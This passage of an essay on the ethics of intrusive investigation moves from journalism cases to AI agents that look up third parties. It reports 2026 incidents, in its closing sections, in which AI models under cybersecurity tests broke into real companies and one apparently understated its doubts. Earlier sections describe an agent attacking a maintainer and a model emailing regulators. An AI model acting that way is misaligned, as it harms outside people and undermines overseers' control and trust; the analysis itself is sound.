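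Food Lion sued ABC over the reporters' methods rather than for defamation, which would have required it to prove that ABC had knowingly or recklessly broadcast something false. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Landmark Food Lion case*, a jury found ABC liable in December 1996 and set the damages the next month. In *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999), the Fourth Circuit overturned most of the award.

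| Claim | Jury's award | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compensation | $1,400 | Nothing |
| Fraud, punishment | $5,545,750, which the trial judge cut to $315,000 | Nothing |
| Disloyalty to an employer | $1 | $1 |
| Trespass | $1 | $1 |

The fraud claim failed because the lies hadn't caused Food Lion's alleged losses. Food Lion had paid the reporters for work they did, and Dale's supervisor said she would "make a good meat wrapper". It had also spent money on training them, but any new employee was free to leave after a week. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented on this point, arguing that an ordinary recruit might stay, whereas these two had never meant to. He also noted that Barnett had sold her own camera crew food she thought was out of date instead of throwing it away.

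The court upheld the trespass claim only because the women filmed against Food Lion's interests in areas closed to the public, which exceeded their permission to be there to wrap meat and serve customers. The judges didn't think that lying on a job application makes an employee a trespasser, just as hiding her identity doesn't make a restaurant critic one. The court also refused to let Food Lion recover the sales it lost after the broadcast, because that would have let it avoid the stricter rules for defamation.

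ABC had much better grounds than the News of the World. It had a specific report about a danger to health, and Food Lion would probably have cleaned up before an official visit. The condition about open means is the hardest for ABC to meet, because former employees were willing to speak on camera and did. ABC could answer that Food Lion would have called them disgruntled, which is a good reason to film the meat but a weaker one to film in the employees' break room.

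### Publishing what somebody else intercepted

Reporters also receive material from people who broke the law to get it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001) concerned a mobile phone call between two leaders of a teachers' union in Pennsylvania during a pay dispute. An unknown person intercepted the call, and an opponent of the union's demands gave a tape of it to the radio presenter Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. In the call, one of the leaders talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members.

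The Court held by six votes to three that the constitutional right to free speech protected the broadcast, even though a federal law forbade it. Vopper had not taken part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully and had used it to inform people about a matter of public concern. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, stressed that the tape contained a possible threat of violence. Without their votes there was no majority for a broader rule, so the decision is a weak precedent for broadcasting a stolen recording of a celebrity's marital breakdown.

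The majority thought the normal way to deter interception was to punish the interceptor, but that doesn't work when nobody knows who he is, as in this case. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, warned that an eavesdropper could "anonymously launder the interception through a third party", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. FindLaw's *An economy of information in this information economy* describes the dissenters' support for Congress's attempt to "dry up the market" for such recordings.

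Whether publication rewards the intruder depends on what he wanted. A blackmailer gains nothing from it, but someone who intercepted the call to embarrass the union got what he hoped for. The dissenters are right to count this reward against publication. Publication may still be justified when the alternative is to keep quiet about a threat, provided the publisher didn't ask for the recording, pay for it or help to make it. If the same man keeps bringing new tapes, the publisher knows that using each one encourages the next, and she can less easily claim that she plays no part in the interceptions.

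British editors have less freedom to use intercepted material. The Editors' Code forbids them to seek or publish it unless the public interest justifies doing so.

### Investigating from public sources

Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can find, such as satellite images and videos on social media. In 2018 BBC Africa Eye examined a video in which soldiers shot two women and two young children. Cameroon's government had dismissed the footage as fake. The journalists matched a mountain ridge in the background to a place in northern Cameroon, used shadows to date the killings to the spring of 2015, and identified three of the soldiers. In 2020 a Cameroonian military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

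The main guide to open-source investigation is the Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley and the United Nations Human Rights Office launched in 2020. It is meant for investigations into international crimes and human rights abuses, and covers information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Sending a friend request under a false name to see someone's private posts is therefore not open-source investigation.

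Under the protocol's rule of data minimisation, investigators should collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. They should assess the risks before they begin, hide their searches from people who might retaliate, and store what they find securely. They also have to consider people who never agreed to take part. A man who filmed a massacre from his window may be in danger if investigators publish the angle of his shot, because soldiers can work out which window he filmed from.

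Minimisation can conflict with the protocol's advice to preserve evidence, because websites often delete violent videos and an investigator can't always tell which ones a court will need. She could reasonably save a video of an attack before she knows who appears in it, but she has much less reason to save the family photographs of everyone who commented on it.

### The wrong men in Boston

After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, thousands of Reddit users searched photographs of the crowd for anyone with a suspicious bag. Three days later the New York Post put two spectators with bags on its front page. Neither had anything to do with the attack, and one was a 17-year-old runner.

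That evening the FBI released pictures of its actual suspects. People online decided one of them resembled Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing from Brown University since March, and his name spread overnight. His family, who had set up a Facebook page to look for him, received a lot of abuse and took the page down. The bombers turned out to be two brothers named Tsarnaev. Reddit's general manager apologised to the Tripathi family. On 23 April members of Brown's rowing crew spotted Tripathi's body in a river in Providence.

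The searchers' aim was excellent, and they were mostly looking at public photographs. But they had very little evidence against anyone, since a great many people carry bags or look somewhat like a blurred picture. They also published their guesses while still checking them. If they had sent the photographs to the FBI and kept the names to themselves, a person they wrongly suspected would have faced a few questions from an agent instead of a night of threats. The Editors' Code allows no public-interest exception to its rule on accuracy, and the Post's front page illustrates why.

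### Leaked databases and AI searches

In 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, based on 11.5 million documents that an anonymous source had taken from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. They ran lists of politicians' names through the files, which looks rather like a fishing expedition because they had no prior evidence against most of those politicians. The best defence is that politicians owe the public an account of their finances, so a check limited to them is more like a routine audit than a search of private citizens. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which ran the project, later put the names of companies and their owners online but withheld emails, passports and bank details. Tunick similarly distinguishes a newsworthy event from details of it that aren't newsworthy.

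Buying data is harder to defend than receiving it. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records, some of them bought on Russia's black market, to identify the security officers who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Russia was refusing to investigate, so there was no better way to find out the truth about an attempted murder. But the money went to people who will also sell a woman's phone records to her violent husband. I think investigating an attempted murder justified buying the records, but a story about a footballer's divorce wouldn't.

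AI makes it easy to search a leak without a question in mind. A reporter can ask a language model to go through a million emails and list anything scandalous, much as an officer with a general warrant could search a whole house. If someone took the emails without consent, she would still need grounds for such a search under the Editors' Code. She can reduce the intrusion by asking only about people and conduct she already has reason to suspect.

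A journalist who uses a search tool also has to check its results. Suppose a face-matching program compares a picture of a bomber with a million faces and wrongly matches one in 100,000. It will return about ten innocent people, so even if it also finds the bomber, each name has only about a one in eleven chance of being right. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat whatever a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. Applied to face matching, that rule means nobody should publish a name, or phone the person's employer about it, because of the match alone.

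### What the reporter still owes

The importance of a story may cancel the wrong done to some of its subjects but not to others. Food Lion plausibly has no complaint about journalists revealing the age of its meat, because a shop has no right to keep that from the people who will eat it. But the employees chatting in the break room had done nothing to lose their claim not to be filmed, and the programme's importance doesn't remove their complaint.

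The public interest might only excuse a reporter who had to decide in seconds whether to keep recording, meaning that she acted wrongly but doesn't deserve blame. That excuse doesn't fit an editor who studies the evidence, writes down her reasons and sends somebody in, because she is claiming that the public interest permits what she plans to do. If it doesn't, she should change the plan.

It seems better to say that the public interest can outweigh the wrong and still leave her with obligations. She should cut the break-room conversations, blur the faces of people who were following orders and delete footage she doesn't need. She should also put the allegations to the company before she publishes them. The $2 awarded to Food Lion doesn't measure what ABC still owed. The jury awarded such small sums because Food Lion couldn't put a figure on its loss, not because the jurors had weighed the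 wrong against the story.

A reporter's obligation to the person she investigated is clearest when the tip was false. If she secretly films a butcher for a week and he turns out to be honest, she may have been justified, but he lost his privacy because of her mistake. Unless telling him would endanger a source, she should tell him what she did and destroy the recordings. The Editors' Code doesn't require this, so he may never learn that he had anything to complain about.

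### Who may decide

The editor is a poor judge of her own case because she wants the story and may be under pressure to sell papers, as the judge said Coulson was. But if reporters needed a permit from the state, ministers could block investigations into themselves. The British system therefore lets the editor decide first and has IPSO judge afterwards whether her belief was reasonable at the time. The written record matters because an editor who already knows what she found can easily convince herself that she expected it.

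This works only if IPSO can find out what happened. The News of the World falsely told its regulator, the public and Parliament that only one of its journalists had hacked phones. IPSO can now open investigations without a complaint, and it gives editors confidential advice beforehand, though they don't have to follow it. Newspapers could also require approval from someone who gains nothing from the story. The Sun's editor consulted the managing editor and the head of the legal department before the call-centre investigation. That is better than deciding alone, although all three worked for the same paper.

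Amateurs usually have no such arrangements. The Reddit users who named Sunil Tripathi had no editor and no contract with a regulator, and most used pseudonyms, so his family could complain to the website but would have found it hard to complain to the people who accused him.

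## What AI agents owe the people they look up

A person who asks an AI agent to look somebody up has no editor either. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening files and sending messages. The person who sets the task is its principal, and the person being looked up is a third party. She didn't choose the agent or agree to anything, and she will probably never learn that somebody asked about her. The man who worked out where Ingrid lives had to spend an evening on it. With an agent, he could type "find out everything about her" and do something else while it searched.

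Most people who type that have better reasons than he did. Suppose Maya is going to dinner with Daniel, whom she met on a dating app. She wants to know that he is who he claims to be and that he hasn't hurt anyone. An agent can check whether his photographs appear elsewhere under another name, and search news reports and public court records for violence. It may also find his brother's online fundraiser for addiction treatment and the price Daniel paid for his flat, neither of which bears on her safety.

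The right search would be different if she knew him in another way.

| Daniel is Maya's | What she needs to know | What the agent should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Whether he is real, and whether he has been violent | His home address, debts, family and health |
| Prospective tenant | Whether he can pay and how he treated his last flat | His religion, politics and past relationships |
| Neighbour, in a quarrel over a fence | Where the boundary runs | Nearly everything about Daniel himself |

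How deeply an AI agent searches matters, and so does the source it uses. Confirming a man's job on his employer's website takes one step, while matching his writing to an account where he discusses his depression takes many, and he posted anonymously to prevent it. A conviction in a court's public register is fair to read, but looking up the same conviction in a hacked database also exposes the private messages of everyone else in it.

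"Everything" is therefore almost never the right scope, but Maya probably didn't mean it literally. The agent can work out what she needs to know and look for that.

### Whether a user can lend an agent permission

An agent has no more right to look than its principal does. If Maya may not read Daniel's email, she may not send an agent to read it for her. Hewlett-Packard likewise could not make an intrusion permissible by hiring subcontractors to carry it out.

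This sets only an upper limit, and an agent may have to stop well short of it because it knows less than its principal does. If Daniel threatened Maya last week, she may have good reason to find out where he lives. But the agent has only her word for it, and a man hunting for his former wife would tell the same story. A private detective in that position could meet the client, ask to see a police report and turn down the case.

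In one respect, an agent can protect Daniel better than Maya could. If she asks only whether he has any convictions for violence, the agent can read forty pages, answer no and leave out the fundraiser. She would have seen it if she had searched herself. The agent still intrudes a little, like the secretary who went through a rival's letters, and the benefit disappears if the company that runs it keeps the forty pages.

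### Searches that cost almost nothing

Lermen and colleagues found that an agent can try to identify a stranger for a few dollars. When a search took an evening, people mostly did it only if they had a strong reason or an obsession. Suppose that 1,000 people have first dates this week and ten of them would spend an evening looking up the other person. If an agent can do it while they get dressed, perhaps 600 will ask it to. Sixty times as many people are then looked up, even though the daters are no more curious than before.

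The addition of 590 searchers isn't a good argument for making searches hard again, since some of them had reason to check and had lacked the time or skill. But a tired human tends to stop once the main question is settled, while an agent will continue for as long as its instructions allow. The effort involved used to limit searches, so the agent's developer now has to build in a stopping point.

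### Refusing, and asking why

An agent could refuse to look up any private individual. That would protect Daniel from idle curiosity, but Maya might go to dinner with a man who has put two women in hospital. She might also turn to a people-search website, which would sell her his address even if she didn't want it.

Clare's Law, a scheme in England and Wales, offers a better model. Since 2014, it has let anyone ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse. The police check their records and disclose what they find only if the person asking needs it for protection, and they never hand over the whole file. The scheme is for people in relationships, so it may not help Maya before Friday, but an agent could answer her in much the same way.

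The agent could also ask her why she wants to know. An honest user may find that insulting, for the same reason that the wife resented her husband's interest in her hotel receipt. The question is also a poor filter. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 people who ask for a search like Maya's are stalkers. All 50 will say they are worried about their safety, so the question won't identify any of them, and it will annoy some of the other 9,950.

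The agent does better to choose an answer that would do little damage if the user were lying. If it reports that Daniel's photographs match his name and that it found no record of violence, Maya has most of what she needs, and a stalker in her place would still not have an address. The agent can then ask "What would you like to be sure of before Friday?", which limits the search without asking her to defend herself. The few people who do need an address, such as a woman applying for a court order against a man who has threatened her, can usually get help from the police, a lawyer or the court. But those routes can be slow, and withholding the address will be a real loss for some of these people.

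### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The Spec now has five core values. One is care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. The people affected ought to include those an agent looks up, such as Daniel.

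*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old. The rules that no user can override now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information. Models also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. But OpenAI has moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it. Many side effects fall on third parties, so it is odd to let the user waive the rule, though Mowshowitz suggests the change may make little practical difference.

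He found the Spec's "red lines" unchanged. In them, OpenAI (2025) rules out using its models for mass surveillance and commits to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". On a literal reading, this commitment covers only Maya, because Daniel isn't interacting with an AI. Looking up one man isn't mass surveillance either, although a million users each looking up one person would together come fairly close to it.

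A new example in the Spec also concerns the user's own secrets. In Loupia's account, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy she mentioned in another conversation. OpenAI describes its consumer agents, called dots, in similar terms, promising in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) to "help protect your information".

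One long-standing rule does protect outsiders. In an undated document on privacy, OpenAI says it trains its models to decline some requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, even if the information is public. In an example from earlier versions of the Spec, a model may provide a public official's office phone number but should withhold their personal number.

A rule about what a model tells its user suits a chatbot better than an agent. Suppose the man tells his agent to send flowers to Ingrid's house. The agent could find her address and place the order without ever showing him the address. Ingrid would still receive a bouquet at home from someone she had never told where she lived. The rule would have to cover what the agent searches for and does, as well as what it tells him.

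Anthropic published its current guidance for its model Claude, a constitution, in January 2026. It relies more on judgment and character than OpenAI's approach, which Mowshowitz describes as one of principles and rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among other things, and behave like a conscientious professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties for a client. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. For Maya's request, that reasoning supports the narrow answer. But Daniel can't predict what Claude will decide, whereas he could at least look up a rule.

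Neither document guarantees much about how models behave. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI admits the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Looking for wrongdoing nobody asked about

Suppose an agent is matching a company's invoices to its payments and notices that one supplier has the same bank account as the finance director. It should tell the person who gave it the task, as an honest bookkeeper would. Whether it should then open the director's emails to find out more is a separate question.

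Both companies discourage this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own mission, not a goal for its models to pursue independently. The 2025 Spec also told models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm, and distinguishes this from intervening against harms that nobody asked Claude to address. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting its principals to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, did sometimes email regulators or journalists when it found planted evidence of fraud and had been told to act boldly.

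Simple arithmetic supports the restriction. Suppose one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an agent that searches for fraud flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. In a million accounts, it will flag 900 guilty people and 9,990 innocent ones. If it reads the mail of everyone it flags, about eleven innocent people will lose their privacy for every guilty one.

The restriction is hardest to accept when the agent works for the wrongdoer. If a finance director is stealing, the agent can refuse to continue, but the theft may go on if it tells nobody else. A human bookkeeper in that position might be right to call the police. But she has usually seen the firm from the inside for years, and she would make any mistake at only one firm, while copies of an AI agent could make the same mistake at thousands of firms at once.

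### Tests of what agents give away

Researchers have tested agents' discretion in some detail, but mostly whether an agent keeps its own user's secrets. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, 117 everyday tasks in which an agent can see a user's messages, calendar, shopping list and other apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, which is on the same screen as the user's personal shopping list. Each task specifies what the message must include and what it must leave out. The benchmark's idea of a suitable flow of information comes from Nissenbaum's theory.

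Of 15 agents, 12 leaked something in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. How well an agent did the task did not predict how discreet it was.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |

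An agent can also get a low leakage rate by refusing tasks, so Goel and Gurevych divide each agent's leakage rate by the share of tasks it attempted. One agent leaked in 18.8% of tasks but refused 41.9%, so its adjusted rate is 18.8/58.1, or about 32%.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the program that generated the tasks favoured ones that other agents had completed while leaking badly. Goel and Gurevych recommend using the results only to compare agents, and the differences between agents are still large. Three simple safeguards cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points while improving performance on the tasks, so much of the leaking seems to have been unnecessary for doing the tasks well.

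*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs. The benchmark has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Every sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it, which the agent doesn't see, and each task can be done without telling anyone else. Six models kept to the lists in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but got through only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences without a leak. That is roughly what one would expect if each task were an independent risk (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51 and 0.681⁶ ≈ 0.10), so an assistant that keeps to the lists in nine tasks out of ten will probably leak something over a week of work.

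Instructing the models to protect privacy changed the rate for individual tasks by at most 3.2 points. The defence that gives the paper its title makes the agent plan first. The agent must trace where each piece of information came from, work out what the recipient could infer, and then shorten the message, drop it or ask the user. The defence raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 points. Asking the user more often let the agent complete more tasks she had authorised, but gave her more decisions to make.

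Some of the facts in this benchmark do belong to outsiders. In a pilot study with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks, 67 of them in tasks the agent completed successfully. The agent told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction. While arranging a meeting to dismiss an employee, it revealed to her that there had been a covert investigation. The benchmark counts this as a privacy failure, and from the employer's point of view it was one. But the employee surely had the most to complain of, and she found out about the investigation only because of the agent's mistake.

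Both benchmarks score only what an agent sends or posts, not what it reads. An agent could read every message Daniel ever sent to a mutual friend and still get full marks, as long as it didn't forward any. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring what an agent owes. It tests 17 models on duties from the law of agency as they negotiate refunds, bills and sales. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the models breached at least one of these duties, for instance by revealing the lowest price the user would take. But these duties are owed to the user, and although Liu also wrote a procedure for detecting false claims to the other side, the published results leave it out.

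The identification tests by Wen and Li and by Lermen and colleagues do concern outsiders, but they measure whether an agent can find a person, not whether it stops once it has found enough. A test of restraint would not be hard to build. Researchers could invent a person like Daniel, scatter 50 facts about him across a set of websites, mark the four that bear on Maya's safety, and count how many of the other 46 the agent opened, kept or passed on.

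### Strangers' details in the wrong hands

Some AI assistants have already given users other people's contact details. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Barry Smethurst, who was waiting for a train in northern England, had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for the rail company's helpline. It gave him the mobile number of James Gray, a man in Oxfordshire with no connection to the railway. Meta replied that Gray's number was already public and resembled the helpline's, but overlooked that Gray had presumably published it for people who wanted to reach him. Later that year, reporters at Futurism asked xAI's chatbot Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures, and it gave a correct current home address for ten of them.

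An OpenClaw agent went further in February 2026, after Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library Matplotlib, rejected its code because the project wanted contributions from humans. The agent looked through his past work, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The anonymous person who ran it later said they hadn't told it to attack him. If that is true, nobody had asked a question about Shambaugh, but the agent investigated him anyway. The person who ran the agent is still responsible for it, just as an owner is responsible for a dog he lets loose in a park.

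### The household exemption

A third party who finds out about a search will often have no legal claim against the user. In the European Union, the GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would need a legal ground for keeping an address book. The exemption probably covers Maya's search for a date, but it doesn't cover her as a landlord, because letting a flat is a business.

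The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had put up a web page about her colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The court held that publishing information to the whole internet isn't a household activity. In 2014 it ruled that the exemption didn't cover a camera that František Ryneš, a Czech man, had installed after attacks on his home, because it also filmed the public path and the entrance to the house opposite. The court added that his wish to protect his family and property could still justify the filming.

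These cases leave the neighbour's position uncertain. If Maya looks up the fence once, her search seems as domestic as keeping an address book. Telling an agent to check everything her neighbour posts and keep a log is much more like using Ryneš's camera. I think the law should cover that monitoring, since the neighbour has as much reason to mind the log as the camera.

The exemption protects the user but not necessarily the company, because the GDPR still applies to businesses that provide the means for personal activities. A company's duties depend largely on whether it is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. Maya decides the purpose, but the agent works out most of the method. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. They thought it would generally be hard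 to establish who controlled an agent's decision, because an agent often combines a model, tools and services from different suppliers. They also described a paradox about records. Someone investigating Daniel's complaint would need a log of what the agent read about him, but that log would be another file on him.

If the company is the controller, it will normally have to notify Daniel within a month. A woman whose stalker was looking her up would want such a notice. But it could endanger Maya if Daniel is violent and guesses that she looked him up. The law has exceptions for notices that would defeat the purpose of the processing or take disproportionate effort, and companies will probably rely on them.

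The EU's AI Act adds little because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which many agents are not, and the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

American law depends more on the purpose of the search. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of a screening company's report must tell the tenant, who can dispute any mistakes. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle claims that it had marketed profiles to employers without following the same law. A company whose agent regularly compiled profiles of tenants for landlords might face a similar claim. These rules don't apply to Maya's date, and a lawsuit for intrusion will usually fail if the agent read only public pages.

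### Duties to people who are not users

If Maya hired a human investigator who broke into Daniel's flat, Daniel could sue them both, because following a client's orders is no defence. Daniel can't sue a piece of software. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should design agents to obey the laws that would bind a human in their place, even when the principal wants otherwise. This would stop the burglary, or its digital equivalent, but most of what an agent can learn about Daniel is legal to look at.

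Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a broader standard in 2024. They argued that an assistant can go wrong by putting its user's interests too far ahead of other people's, so developers should judge it by its effects on society as well as on the user. This is a sensible aim, but Daniel can't hold anyone to it until it is turned into specific duties. At the least, an agent should search only for what the user's purpose requires, stop when it has that, and not keep anything else it finds. It should also check that it has the right Daniel before it reports anything bad about him, since he could lose a flat because of a namesake's conviction.

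Outsiders also need somewhere to complain. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. AI companies could offer something similar, so that Ingrid could ask their agents not to look for her home. A complete opt-out would be a mistake, because a man could use it to hide his convictions from women he meets. But knowing someone's address rarely helps a stranger judge whether it's safe to have dinner with them, so the companies could let anyone withhold it without giving a reason.

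## AI agents that obtain access they were not given

Many of the facts that people send AI agents to find are behind a login. Suppose Nadia, who runs a department, asks her company's agent what the department spent on software last year. The figure is in a finance office folder that Nadia's account can't open. While searching old chat messages, the agent comes across a finance clerk's password. It can ask for access, stop and tell Nadia what is missing, or use the password.

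Nadia may well be entitled to the figure, but that doesn't entitle her to break into the finance folder, just as Allen's worker could not break into the files for her wage statement. She therefore can't authorise an agent to do it for her, even though using the password would be quickest.

### Gaining the power to enter, entering and reading

If the agent saves the password for later, it gains the ability to log in, which only the finance office had the right to grant. If it logs in, it enters a system the office had closed to it, and the office has grounds for complaint even if the agent logs out at once. If it then reads the payroll while looking for the software bills, it also intrudes on everyone whose salary it sees. Those employees would have the same grounds for complaint if the agent had used a valid login.

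Thomson would say that an agent that only holds the password hasn't yet violated anyone's right to privacy. Véliz would say that it has, if it got the password in order to look, now or in other circumstances. An agent's intentions are hard to determine, but researchers can rerun its session many times and count how often it uses the password when easier ways to do the task are blocked. Those circumstances are also much more likely than a quarrel with a roommate, because agents constantly run into folders they can't open.

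Thomson's view fits an agent that only notices the password in a message it was allowed to read. The agent couldn't help seeing the password, and it should warn the clerk. Saving the password is more like copying Miranda's house key, which wrongs her whether or not it violates her right to privacy.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models being tested were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

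Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

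In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In September Anthropic assessed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | How it regarded the outside systems | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | It reached its limit on text |
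| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded users' records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Mostly a simulation | Broke into a company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised that the company was real |

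By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the first three organisations affected. Neither had noticed anything.

Meta and Google had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's disclosure on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular had misconfigured the test. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the models reportedly retrieved no information. Even if the models read nothing, the companies can still complain about the break-in.

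Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they don't show that three companies independently made the same mistake. But the connection error isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model then took unauthorised actions there.

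### What Anthropic concluded

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now found that the models tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

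To test for bias, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original session separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps during the session. It had interpreted new evidence to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

The researchers also reran the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the systems were real, the share of runs in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when the researchers added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet.

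The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in reruns from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. On Véliz's view, this matters because the company's protection depended largely on luck.

Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide evidence of what they had done and had no goals beyond the exercises. But when researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers it was told would stay private and in 13% of the others, so it may have understated its doubts when it wasn't promised privacy.

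Newer models behave better, but still not well enough. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably overestimates, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The independent evaluator METR is also investigating the incidents.

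### The duty to check before entering

Before an agent enters a closed system, it has a duty to check whether the system is real and whether someone entitled to give permission has done so. This inquiry protects the third party, whereas the manager who suspected a leak could learn the truth only by reading her employee's mail. The checks need not intrude on anyone, since the agent can reread its instructions, look up who owns a website, or ask. If the system matches the agent's instructions in some details but not others, the agent should check with whoever assigned the task before going further.

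It isn't enough for an AI agent to check that a target is real. Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, and in reruns it acted against the company's site 69% of the time without further proof of this and 67% of the time with it. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. But the model rarely raised the question of permission by itself.

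When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's system, and every time it admitted it had no such permission. "Who gave permission for this system?" is a better question than "Is this allowed?" because the answer has to name somebody. The question also helps an agent that can't tell whether its surroundings are real, since the organiser of a genuine exercise can say which targets are part of it.

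Checking isn't always enough either. The research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a sealed replica. An agent trying to finish a task is a poor judge of whether it may access a system, just as a police officer who wants a warrant is a poor judge of whether the search is justified.

When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it gave a figure of 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. Suppose that breaking into a real company is a wrong of 100 and finishing the exercise is worth 2. The expected wrong is 5 at the first estimate, so the model should stop, but only 1 at an estimate of 1%, so it may continue, although only its estimate has changed. If asking the organiser first is a loss of 0.1, it is better than going ahead at either estimate.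 At 1%, asking is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.1, or about 1.9, and going ahead is worth 1.

An agent also needs a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. When researchers reran the research model's session with a way to give up without penalty, the model always used it soon after finding its target gone. Whoever sets an agent a task should therefore make sure the agent can ask someone and can give up.

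### Whether believing in a simulation excuses anyone

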